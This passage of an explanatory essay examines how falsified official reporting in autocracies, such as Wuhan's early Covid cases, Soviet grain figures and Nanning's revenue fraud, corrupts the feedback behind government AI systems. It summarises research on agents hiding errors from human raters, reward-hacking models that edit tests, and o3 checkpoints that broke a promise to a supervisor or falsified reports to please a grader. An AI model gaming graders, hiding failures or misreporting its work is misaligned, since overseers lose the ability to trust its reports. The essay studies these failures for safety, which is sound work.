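# AI systems that serve rulers who are told what they want to hear

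## How a ruler's ignorance becomes an AI system's problem

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast unrest, watch for epidemics, allocate benefits and advise leaders. These systems depend on information that people supply, such as case reports, survey answers, police files and assessments of earlier decisions. In some states, much of this information is false because an official can lose his post for reporting an unfavorable figure and a citizen can go to prison for giving an honest opinion. Political scientists have long studied how such false information affects rulers, and it also misleads software that learns from it.

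The start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how officials can keep bad news out of a computer system. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, China built a network that let hospitals report patients' details directly to disease-control officers in Beijing, bypassing local politicians. In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began to see clusters of unexplained pneumonia, which had its own category in the network. By 30 December the city's disease-control offices had counted 25 cases, but none had reached Beijing through the network. Steven Lee Myers found, in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald in March 2020, that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases out because they did not want to send bad news upward. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, by the political scientist Dali Yang (2026), adds that the head of the national disease-control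 centre first learned of the outbreak from social media. The network used no machine learning, and as far as anyone knows its software worked, but an AI system monitoring the same data would also have found nothing unusual.

### Serving a principal

An AI system's principal is the person or body whose goals the system is meant to serve. Here that is usually a ruler or a central government, "the centre" for short. Subordinate officials collect the data, report to the centre and often operate the system as well. Aligning a system with its principal means getting it to pursue the principal's goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide alignment into three steps, any of which can go wrong: the principal works out what she wants, she conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into actions.

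A system can be aligned in this sense whether or not its goals are good. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment and distinguish it from social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everybody the system affects. Software that identifies a ruler's critics without error serves the ruler accurately but may be a disaster for the critics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "alignment" more broadly and counts a system as misaligned if it lets its user dominate other people. The narrow sense is more useful for asking why rulers' own systems fail them, but a system that is aligned in that sense doesn't necessarily benefit the population.

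A specification failure occurs when the goal written into a system differs from the goal its principal has. Suppose a ruler wants a contented population and sets software to steer local governments towards fewer citizen complaints. Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist who spent about fifteen years in the archives of communist Eastern Europe, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that complaints fell as the regimes approached collapse, because people who had stopped trusting the government stopped writing to it. This suggests that the software would steer local governments away from the ruler's goal, even if every complaint in its database were genuine.

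In a feedback failure, the goal may be right, but the information used to train, judge or correct the system is false or missing. For example, Beijing wanted to hear about unexplained pneumonia and had a network for reporting it, but the first cases from Wuhan were not entered until 3 January 2020, too late to serve as an early warning.

A bad specification and false information can be hard to separate, because developers now convey goals to software largely through examples and ratings, and a system that learns from false examples ends up with a false goal too. Where the error began still matters because the repairs differ. A principal can rewrite a bad specification, but a principal who cannot see the outcomes needs an independent channel, meaning a source of information that the people being judged cannot alter. Thailand and Japan provided one in mid-January 2020 when they detected imported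 COVID-19 cases, which Yang notes gave Chinese health officials an early and concrete warning.

### Officials and their figures

Upward misreporting, the habit of sending false or selective reports to superiors who can reward or punish, does not require a conspiracy. Wei Peng, a doctor at a fever clinic in Wuhan, said in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* (2020) that he gained nothing by reporting a case and that nobody would blame him for leaving it out. Colleagues who did speak up were reprimanded, so a great many people stayed silent.

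Goodhart's law applies when superiors judge their subordinates by a number. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*).

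*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In regressional failure, the measure never matched the goal exactly. In extremal failure, the measure matches the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In causal failure, the two move together without one causing the other, so changing the measure doesn't change the goal. In adversarial failure, people who know about the measure game it. The first three would happen even if every official were honest. Adversarial failure requires people who gain from a better number, which includes most of the hierarchy where careers depend on the numbers.

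Misreporting also tends to build up. Putkaradze (2024) points out in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that when an adviser who has been shading the figures switches to the truth, the country suddenly looks worse. He can't explain the drop without confessing, and if he doesn't explain it, the ruler will blame his incompetence. The safe course is therefore to keep the lie at least as large as it was, and in Putkaradze's equations the ruler's control decays while he still thinks things are going reasonably well. Putkaradze allows an exception for small lies, which an adviser can withdraw unnoticed amid ordinary fluctuations. Software built on such reports takes in errors that lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out as data accumulate, the way random errors tend to.

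### The dictator's dilemma

Citizens also distort the record, because honesty can be dangerous. The economist Ronald Wintrobe begins *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) with the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities took to sending him every prize they had, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly. Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe argues that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether people worship him or merely obey him. The more the ruler threatens his subjects, the more they fear to say or do anything that might displease him. The more they fear him, "the less the dictator knows what they are really thinking", and the less he knows, the more reason he has to feel insecure.

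*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that repression deprives rulers of information but questions whether this makes them less secure. In its model, a popular ruler always hears cheers, and an unpopular ruler hears them with a probability that rises with repression. Suppose a ruler starts with a 40 per cent chance of being popular. If unpopular rulers get cheers one time in ten, applause raises that estimate to about 87 per cent. If they get cheers nine times in ten, it rises only to 43 per cent, so he learns little from the applause. But a repressive state already pays its police, so it can put down a revolt at little extra cost. The most repressive rulers mobilise every time, whether or not there is a threat, and survive. Rulers in the middle range gamble on the cheers being real. Nicolae Ceauşescu lost that gamble in Bucharest in 1989, when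 a crowd that party officials had assembled for him began to jeer. Repression therefore deprives a ruler of knowledge without necessarily weakening his hold on power, but the lost knowledge is what matters for software that has to learn from the cheers.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) examines why people cheer for a government they dislike. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference she declares. Preference falsification means declaring a preference that differs from the private one because the true one is risky. In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of betraying her own view. She does not weigh the merits of the regime, since her one voice will not change it. The reward for joining a side grows with the number of people already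 on it.

Under these assumptions, the same population can publicly support a government for years and then suddenly abandon it. While the opposition looks small, nearly everyone sides with the government in public. If the opposition appears to grow slightly, the people closest to switching join it, which prompts the next group to join, and support for the government can vanish quickly. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran's theory is hard to test directly, because private preferences leave few traces while a regime lasts. If it is right, though, a forecasting system with complete access to public behaviour would have years of examples of public loyalty and perhaps none of its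 collapse.

Powerful people sometimes want to be told a falsehood. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, retells a story from the historian Sima Qian about Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, who brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials kept quiet and some agreed with him. He later prosecuted the ones who had said "deer". Niu reads this as a loyalty test, which worked because everyone could see the animal. The story is a chronicler's anecdote and weak evidence about the Qin court, but it illustrates how statements made to show loyalty can't be used as evidence about their subject, however carefully they are collected.

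### Secret polls, petition offices and internal bulletins

Rulers know they are hearing flattery, and some spend heavily to get around it. Dimitrov's book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) describes how communist regimes in Bulgaria, China and elsewhere did so. Besides using the usual police informants, they ran opinion polls and kept the results secret, maintained offices for citizens' petitions, and had news agencies write bulletins only for leaders.

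The polls were the weakest of these. In another interview, *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), for the China research group CACR, Dimitrov discusses a Bulgarian centre that reported 90 to 92 per cent agreement with official policy. A former employee told him that the staff had warned the leadership the figure could not be true, and that the leadership knew this. Insiders learned to ignore the level of support and look for signs of opposition. Polls became more accurate in the 1980s as fear declined, as Kuran's account would predict.

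Dimitrov rates complaints much higher than surveillance as a source of information. People who ask the state for housing, a job or unpaid wages have no reason to lie about wanting them, whereas people who suspect they are being watched may put on an act. That seems right, but citizens decide whether to complain and what about, and few of the complaints concerned politics. Complaints therefore mainly reveal the material grievances of people who still expect an answer.

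Technology has not made the older channels redundant. According to Dimitrov, China had more secret police informants than East Germany and still relies on informants, because cameras and message monitoring often don't show whether someone means to oppose the state. Whether AI helps autocrats on balance is in dispute, and *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI distorts their decisions.

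Some rulers fell even though they were well informed. Matovski (2024), in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, a review of Dimitrov's book, recounts that Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, knew about both popular discontent and the plot in his own Politburo. The plotters found their courage by reading the security service's reports on that discontent. Dimitrov concludes that the Eastern European regimes foresaw 1989 but could not act on what they knew, because they lacked the money for concessions and people no longer feared them enough for selective repression to work. This fits poorly with the story of Ceauşescu's surprise. The evidence also comes from single-party communist states, the longest-lived kind of dictatorship, where one would expect working channels of information. A ruler with a weaker party may well be closer to Nero in how little he knows.

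### Where distortion enters an AI system

False information can get into a system at six points. Wuhan's reporting network supplies examples for several, though nobody there was training a model.

1. The stated goal. Somebody has to turn the ruler's wish into a quantity that software can pursue, and it is often an official whom the quantity will later judge. He has reason to propose a target he can meet. A ruler may also choose a bad target himself, such as fewer complaints, and find that nobody dares to tell him.

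2. The training data, the past cases from which software extracts its patterns. A model that learned from the Bulgarian polls would predict near-universal contentment. Gaps do damage too. The regimes Dimitrov studied received few complaints from ethnic minorities and recruited few informants among them, so they knew least about the people they were quickest to repress.

3. The labels, the answers that people attach to the training cases. A classifier, which is software that sorts cases into categories, learns to reproduce them. From 3 January 2020 Wuhan's health commission counted a patient as part of the outbreak only if he had visited a particular seafood market or been in close contact with a patient who had. A classifier that learned from those labels would have looked for the market and missed the disease spreading everywhere else.

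4. The live inputs, whatever reaches the system once it is running. Sound training is no protection here. In early January local officials told doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital that health authorities had to confirm each case before anyone reported it, according to a leaked hospital report that the NZ Herald article describes.

5. The evaluation, by which the principal decides whether the system works. In July 2019 more than 8,200 Chinese officials took part in an online drill about a feverish traveller arriving from abroad. It tested how fast they could trace contacts and notify Beijing, and an imaginary traveller embarrassed nobody. With language models, the software behind chatbots, the evaluators are often people rating answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such systems often give answers that fit the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy.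 Niu likens the rating process to Zhao Gao and his deer. The comparison works for the signal, which can reward agreement over truth, and less well for the motive, since most raters are not trying to find out who is loyal.

6. The correction of errors. Somebody has to notice a mistake and be able to say so. Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for "spreading rumours" after he warned former classmates. The system's own output can also reassure the people who ought to be checking it. From 11 January the city announced zero new cases day after day, and the head of the first expert group from Beijing predicted that the epidemic would end if another week passed without any, as *Wuhan officials tried to cover up covid-19 — and sent it careening outward* recounts.

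One false figure can pass through several of these points. A false zero that an official enters today is a live input, and next year it is both training data for a new model and part of the record used to test it. A model that has learned to predict falsified figures will score well on a test made of falsified figures, and the better it predicts them, the more trustworthy it will look.

All of this can happen without a dictator. Strathern was writing about audits in British universities, where a department with a bad figure loses its rating. Democracies also have officials who fear for their careers and are reluctant to bring a minister bad news. Regimes differ in how much officials risk by being honest, and in how many independent channels, such as courts, auditors, opposition parties and newspapers, stay open when officials keep quiet. Even China had some in early 2020, when its journalists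 exposed much of what had gone wrong in Wuhan before the censors stopped them.

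## Formal models of a corrupted feedback channel

In an invented example, a province harvests 100 units of grain. Village, county and provincial officials in turn add 10 per cent to the figure before passing it up, so the centre receives a figure of 100 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 133.1 units. The centre's software assigns 30 per cent of the reported harvest, or 39.9 units, to the cities. Although each level exaggerated by only 10 per cent and the software calculated correctly, the centre's records show 93.2 units left in the countryside, when the real remainder is 60.1.

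Now suppose that the province had a splendid year, harvested 133.1 units and reported every one of them honestly.

| | Padded reports | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| True harvest | 100 | 133.1 |
| Harvest in the centre's database | 133.1 | 133.1 |
| Grain taken | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Grain left, according to the centre | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Grain really left | 60.1 | 93.2 |

The centre can see only the three middle rows, which are the same in both columns, so no software can use them to tell the two cases apart. More reports from the same officials don't help, because they would also be the same in both cases. News of the consequences doesn't help either if it comes through the same channel. When villagers go hungry, word has to pass through three sets of officials who have already vouched for a good harvest.

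One independent measurement helps. If somebody weighs the grain and finds 100 units where the report had 133.1, the centre learns the padding factor, 1.331, and can divide other reports by it. This correction works only as long as officials elsewhere pad at the same rate and nobody changes how much they pad, which is unlikely. China's automatic air-pollution monitors are a real attempt at this kind of independent measurement.

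### True reward and observed reward

Machine-learning researchers came to this problem through faulty sensors and badly written scoring rules. In reinforcement learning, software called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives every situation, or "state", two rewards: the true reward, which measures what the designers care about, and the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function converts the true reward into the observed one, and it can do so differently in each state. If the harvest were the reward, the corruption function would multiply it by 1.331.

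One of their examples is a boat-racing agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained in 2016. It learned to score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Another is an imaginary household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Many learning methods can handle random noise in the reward, but not systematic errors like these.

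Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the real situation from the start. They prove in a "no free lunch" theorem that if any true reward and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is subtracted from 1. A state worth 0.9 in the first world is worth 0.1 in the second, but the corruption function flips the numbers back before the agent sees them. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves the same way in both. If it collects 80 points of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it collects 20 in the other. Caution doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead may be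 in the world where the cake reward is false and the shower reward is real.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a signal that can be corrupted without restriction has no connection with the truth. A second theorem is more worrying because it assumes a much easier task, in which only a few states are corrupt, the agent can move about freely, and good states are plentiful. Even then, in some environments an agent that maximises observed reward does almost as badly as possible, and so does a more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With 100 states open to corruption, the average loss per step approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1. The researchers constructed these worst cases for the proof, but the underlying problem is general. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence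 that could expose an inflated reward. A ruler who hears about each province only from the officials who run it is in the same position.

Learning becomes possible again when the agent can observe a state's reward from somewhere else, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Let q be the largest number of sources that could be corrupt. The agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite time if it can reach every state and has, for each one, either a source known to be sound or more than 2q sources. If at most one source is corrupt, three are enough, because at least two of them will give the true reward. Two are enough only if they agree.

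The voting condition suits broken sensors, which tend to fail separately. Officials under one ruler share a motive, so nearly all of them may be corrupt, and their false reports may agree closely. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one where every source is corrupt in a consistent way, and they suggest that human misjudgement probably needs different assumptions. The useful condition for a ruler is therefore the single sound source, meaning an independent channel.

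They also propose a partial remedy for agents that have no such source. The agent picks at random among the options that look good, instead of taking the one with the highest observed reward. This limits the damage if genuinely good options far outnumber corrupt ones.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Chatbot developers seldom write a reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, software infers a reward from their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards outputs that score well on it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model raters who are honest but can't see everything. A rater sees some trace of the system's work, such as a log file, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to choose whichever behaviour seems better given that belief. Training therefore maximises how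 good the work looks to her, and she may overestimate or underestimate its real value.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the behaviour that is actually best. In deceptive inflation, the system increases the rater's average overestimate and so looks better. In overjustification, the system reduces her average underestimate but achieves less, because it puts too much effort into showing its work. They prove that a system that looks as good as possible, but does not achieve the best possible results, must do at least one of these. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

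Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that has to install CUDA, a software package for Nvidia chips. If a normal attempt fails, it leaves an error message in the log. The agent can also skip the installation, or run it with a setting that discards error messages. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent never tried or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers the empty log to an error message, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

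To illustrate overjustification, they imagine a doctoral student who meets his supervisor for an hour a week. He could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes, but he spends the whole hour on it. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the research suffers because they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

Some officials hide failed harvests, and others keep farmers out of the fields to prepare for inspections. In Lang and colleagues' examples, a rater who trusts too much rewards hidden errors, while one who trusts too little rewards long logs that she would rather not read. A ruler who reacts to false reports by trusting nobody could therefore end up with more paperwork and a smaller harvest.

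Lang and colleagues show that developers can fix this up to a point by working out what each rater can see. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. Even unlimited ratings reveal only an average value for those two cases, so the developers can't learn how much the rater would mind the difference. As in the harvest table, two different realities produce the same record. In four small tests with simulated raters, standard training never found the best behaviour. A version that allowed for the raters' limited view found it in three, one of which Lang and colleagues put down to luck. That version also needed to know exactly what the raters believed, which no ruler knows about his officials.

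### Raters who lie on purpose

Neither model includes deliberate lying. Everitt and colleagues treat corruption as a fixed function, and Lang and colleagues assume that raters say what they think. Officials don't say what they think, the way they distort their reports can change, and they notice what happens to those reports.

In the harvest example, suppose the centre has weighed some grain, found the factor of 1.331, and started to divide every report by it. Officials whose careers depend on the corrected figure can bring it back up to 133.1 by adding 21 per cent at each tier instead of 10, which raises the report to 177.2 before the software divides it by 1.331. But officials who have to deliver the grain have a reason to report less than they harvested. Both the size and the direction of the lie therefore depend on what the centre does with the number. A correction that the software learned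 from last year's lies, and that was right then, may be wrong this year because officials have adjusted to it.

Economists call a rule incentive compatible if nobody gains by misreporting under it. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), reward hacking, in which software scores well by exploiting the scoring, corresponds to a failure of incentive compatibility. On this view, the limits economists have proved for rules also apply to designing better rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies the same thinking to the people who give the ratings, noting that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers, and that a system in use changes the inputs and feedback it will receive later.

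Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse how much damage raters can do by misreporting their preferences. Each rater has her own idea of good behaviour, and the developer wants to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. With one existing training method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gets her way by claiming a strong preference for a feature that neither she nor anyone else cares about.

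A method is strategyproof if honesty is each rater's best choice whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten raters. Their proof uses a result from voting theory that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

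They then give up on perfect protection against lying. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses behaviour that does well even on a pessimistic reading of the result. One extreme rater can shift a median much less than an average. As each person rates more examples, the gain from lying shrinks, and with enough raters and ratings the chosen behaviour approaches the best possible. This requires ratings that cover the options well, and options that let the system adjust each feature without changing the others.

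A median offers much less protection when most people lie in the same direction. In the harvest example, the true figure is 100 but the tiers report 110, 121 and 133.1, so the median is 121. The theorem of Kleine Buening and colleagues shows how little it takes to mislead a method that assumes honesty. It is not about hierarchies, though, because they want the system to serve its raters, whereas a ruler's officials report facts for someone else's benefit.

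Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty without anyone knowing the right answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores an answer by how much it helps another model, the "expert", predict what other participants will answer. The idea is that someone who knows the facts can often guess what others will say, including their mistakes. If all the participants and experts start from the same expectations, nobody gains by being the only one to lie, so honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives higher scores.

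Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). They first trained the model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, which used an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. The retrained model regained most of its lost accuracy and did better than when a judge model with 7 billion parameters graded the answers directly. Judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold difference in size.

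However, only one of the four participants whose answers supplied the retraining pairs was told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover lone liars and that collusion needs further research. If three tiers of officials all pad their figures by a steady 10 per cent, they predict each other's figures perfectly, so there is no obvious reason peer prediction would score them lower.

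Money can deal with a different weakness, raters who don't make the effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies people hired to check an AI system's output who may stop checking. A combination of bonuses and audits keeps them working, even if the designer has misjudged how much they dislike the effort, and it produces more precise estimates than methods that take human labels as given. But an official who could lose his post over a bad harvest needs a very large bonus to report it, and an audit works only if the auditor can find out the truth and isn't afraid of it himself.

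### Models that learn to please the grader

Besides learning a wrong goal from false feedback, a system can learn to pursue high marks for their own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

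Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party rewards, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers had to set the grader against another party because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. The difference in behaviour between the two copies measures reward-seeking.

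They applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little.

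The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership rewards honesty. When the documents reversed these roles, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points over the run. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

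*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work on OpenAI's blog, gives a blunter example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short programming problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original version of gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating behaviour less thoroughly.

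The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their method considerably before it worked, so a model that shows no gap may be sound or may not have absorbed the documents. The finding still matters for any government whose officials grade a system on the ruler's behalf, because a reward-seeking model would favor the officials' wishes over the ruler's wherever it could distinguish the two. Flattery by chatbots may be a mild form of the same tendency.

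### Advisers who cannot take back a lie

Political models begin with the people who lie. Putkaradze uses two equations to express the argument, described above, that advisers are trapped by their earlier reports. The variable v is the gap between the country's real condition and the ruler's plan, and it is negative when the country falls short. The advisers add a distortion e, so the ruler sees v − e.

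dv = α(e − v) dt + σ dW

de = −k g(e, v) dt

In the first equation, the ruler corrects the gap he sees at speed α, while random shocks of size σ, such as bad weather, disturb the country. In the second, the distortion grows at a rate set by k, and faster when the real gap is wider. Because g is never negative, the distortion never shrinks.

Suppose the shortfall is 10 units and the correction rate α is 0.5 per month, the value Putkaradze uses. An honestly informed ruler corrects the shortfall at 5 units a month. If his advisers hide 9 of the 10 units, he sees a shortfall of 1 and corrects it at half a unit a month. He stops when the visible gap closes, with the real shortfall still at 9. If the advisers then hide a little more, the reports show a small surplus, the ruler eases off, and the real shortfall grows. In the simulations, the gap shrinks roughly tenfold in the first year or so, because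 new advisers have not yet started to distort their reports, but by month 150 it is several times its original size.

Consulting more advisers doesn't solve the problem. Putkaradze simulates a ruler who averages the reports of ten advisers. The reports diverge over time, but their average distortion stays close to the real shortfall, so the ruler still sees very little wrong. A ruler who also reacts to trends and to the accumulated gap does no better.

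The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the ruler has no independent channel. The model also has a single ring of advisers who report straight to the ruler, so padding doesn't compound from tier to tier. Putkaradze bases the speed of corruption, k, on how often democracies change leaders, not on observations of any dictatorship. Putkaradze reasons that they usually do so within eight to ten years, takes this as the time a government needs to go bad, and assumes that errors grow a hundredfold in eight years. The prediction that dictatorships deteriorate on roughly this timescale is therefore an input to the model.

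Putkaradze then compares the model with Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, for which both official figures and lower Western estimates exist. He treats the official figure as the plan and the difference between it and the Western estimate as the shortfall v. He keeps his earlier values for α and k, fits two more parameters, and sets the size of the random shocks to match the scatter in the data. The curve fits the data reasonably well. He estimates that advisers grow more cautious once they have misstated the harvest by about 1.6 million tonnes, or 2.5 per cent, and finds this plausible.

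This is weak support, because the model was not tested on new data and the match in scatter is automatic. More seriously, there is no separate record of what Stalin's advisers told him. The grain data would look the same whether the published figures deceived him or he published them to deceive others. Putkaradze cites historical work arguing that Stalin did not know the true harvest during the famine of 1932–33, and thinks Stalin's errors probably persisted through the whole period. The case that Soviet officials misled their ruler rests on that kind of archival evidence, and the equations add little to it.

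### Loyalty in place of competence

Putkaradze takes the advisers as given. The "degenerate autocracy" model in political economy explains how a ruler comes to have such advisers. Repression reduces the immediate threat to him but gives him more to lose if he falls later, so he cares more about whether his subordinates are loyal and less about whether they are competent. Less competent subordinates make a disastrous decision more likely, and those who know better are in no position to stop it. Bad decisions and repression then reinforce each other.

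The ruler in this model is rational and, unlike Nero, not vain. Each choice makes sense for him at the time, yet he ends up in an informational bubble, even in a state with strong institutions. The model assumes that he often has to trade loyalty against competence, which seems plausible where a capable deputy is also a capable rival. It explains how rulers could come to make mistakes like Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, but it doesn't establish that this mechanism produced them. Rulers are also ignorant in Gehlbach and colleagues' model, but there the most repressive can survive without knowing what people think, which suggests that ignorance is less dangerous to them than this model implies.

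The difference between Putkaradze's account and this one matters when a ruler tries to repair an AI system. Putkaradze's advisers know the real harvest, so an automatic scale that they can't tamper with would solve much of the problem. In a degenerate autocracy, the scale may work perfectly, but the people who choose the software's targets, read its output and decide whether to believe it hold their jobs because they are loyal. If the scale shows 100 and the ministry reports 133.1, somebody still has to tell the ruler which figure is wrong.

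## False reports in China's administration and the switch to automatic air monitors

In late June 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's anti-corruption commission and a party working group publicised three cases of local governments falsifying their achievements. In one, Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, had overstated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan (about $417 million). The journalist Alcott Wei (2026) described in the South China Morning Post how the city did it.

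Nanning had given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. Officials later put a price on each plot, from 840,000 to 500 million yuan. The companies paid these prices as "land allocation fees" to the finance department, which recorded them as government revenue. The department then returned the money to the companies and called it compensation for expropriated land. Officials could reuse the same plot, and they used one as many as 18 times.

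For an invented plot priced at 100 million yuan, the accounts would look like this (in millions of yuan):

| | Company's cash | City's cash | Revenue recorded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Company pays the fee | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| City pays "compensation" | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| After a second round | 100 | 0 | 200 |

After two rounds nobody is richer, but the city has reported 200 million yuan of revenue. Every payment was real, so an automatic check of the revenue account against bank records would find nothing wrong. Someone would find the scheme only by comparing the fees with the compensation, which the city recorded under another heading. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) links the deception to the pressure on cities to meet economic targets while a long property slump destroys their usual sources of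 income. A model trained on Nanning's revenue figures would underestimate how badly the slump had hurt the city.

In the second case, officials in a district of Jiuquan, in Gansu province, labelled a landscaping project as flood control and water-pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from special treasury bonds. A classifier trained on such records would learn to count landscaping as flood control, even if all the amounts were correct. The third case, from Zhejiang province, involved hidden debt.

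Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026) summarises the National Audit Office's annual report, which found that 21 provinces and municipalities had used Nanning's method to inflate their revenue by a combined 60 billion yuan in a year. They sent money to public bodies and state-owned companies and took it back as revenue. Their officials did this because superiors judge them partly on revenue growth and on the ratio of debt to revenue, and because counties and townships often have to meet a revenue target before they can receive subsidies.

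The auditors also checked companies that borrow on behalf of local governments. Beijing had listed the most indebted ones and ordered them to clear their hidden debts by June 2027. Six per cent of the companies the auditors surveyed had got off the list without doing so, some by borrowing elsewhere and others by deleting records from the debt monitoring system. According to Caixin's *China Auditor Exposes Local Governments Faking Debt Cleanups* (2026), official data show local governments' hidden debt falling to 10.5 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, but some of that fall may be due to deleted records rather than repayment.

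The 60 billion yuan is a minimum, since it covers only what the auditors found. We also can't tell from it whether the problem is growing. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2017 the same office caught ten city and county governments that had inflated their revenue by a total of 1.5 billion yuan, but that figure came from a single quarter's audit, and auditors don't check the same places each time. The methods have changed little since that audit, which found that a district of Changsha had faked the transfer of government buildings to raise 1.2 billion yuan in fees.

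### Which numbers officials falsify

Most figures have no effect on officials' careers, so officials have little reason to falsify them. In *Juking the Stats?*, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace (2014) argues that they mainly falsify politically sensitive numbers at politically sensitive times. He compares gross domestic product (GDP), which makes headlines, with electricity production and consumption, which few people follow. The two usually move together, since factories and offices need power. If a province reports fast growth while its electricity use barely rises, the growth figure is suspect.

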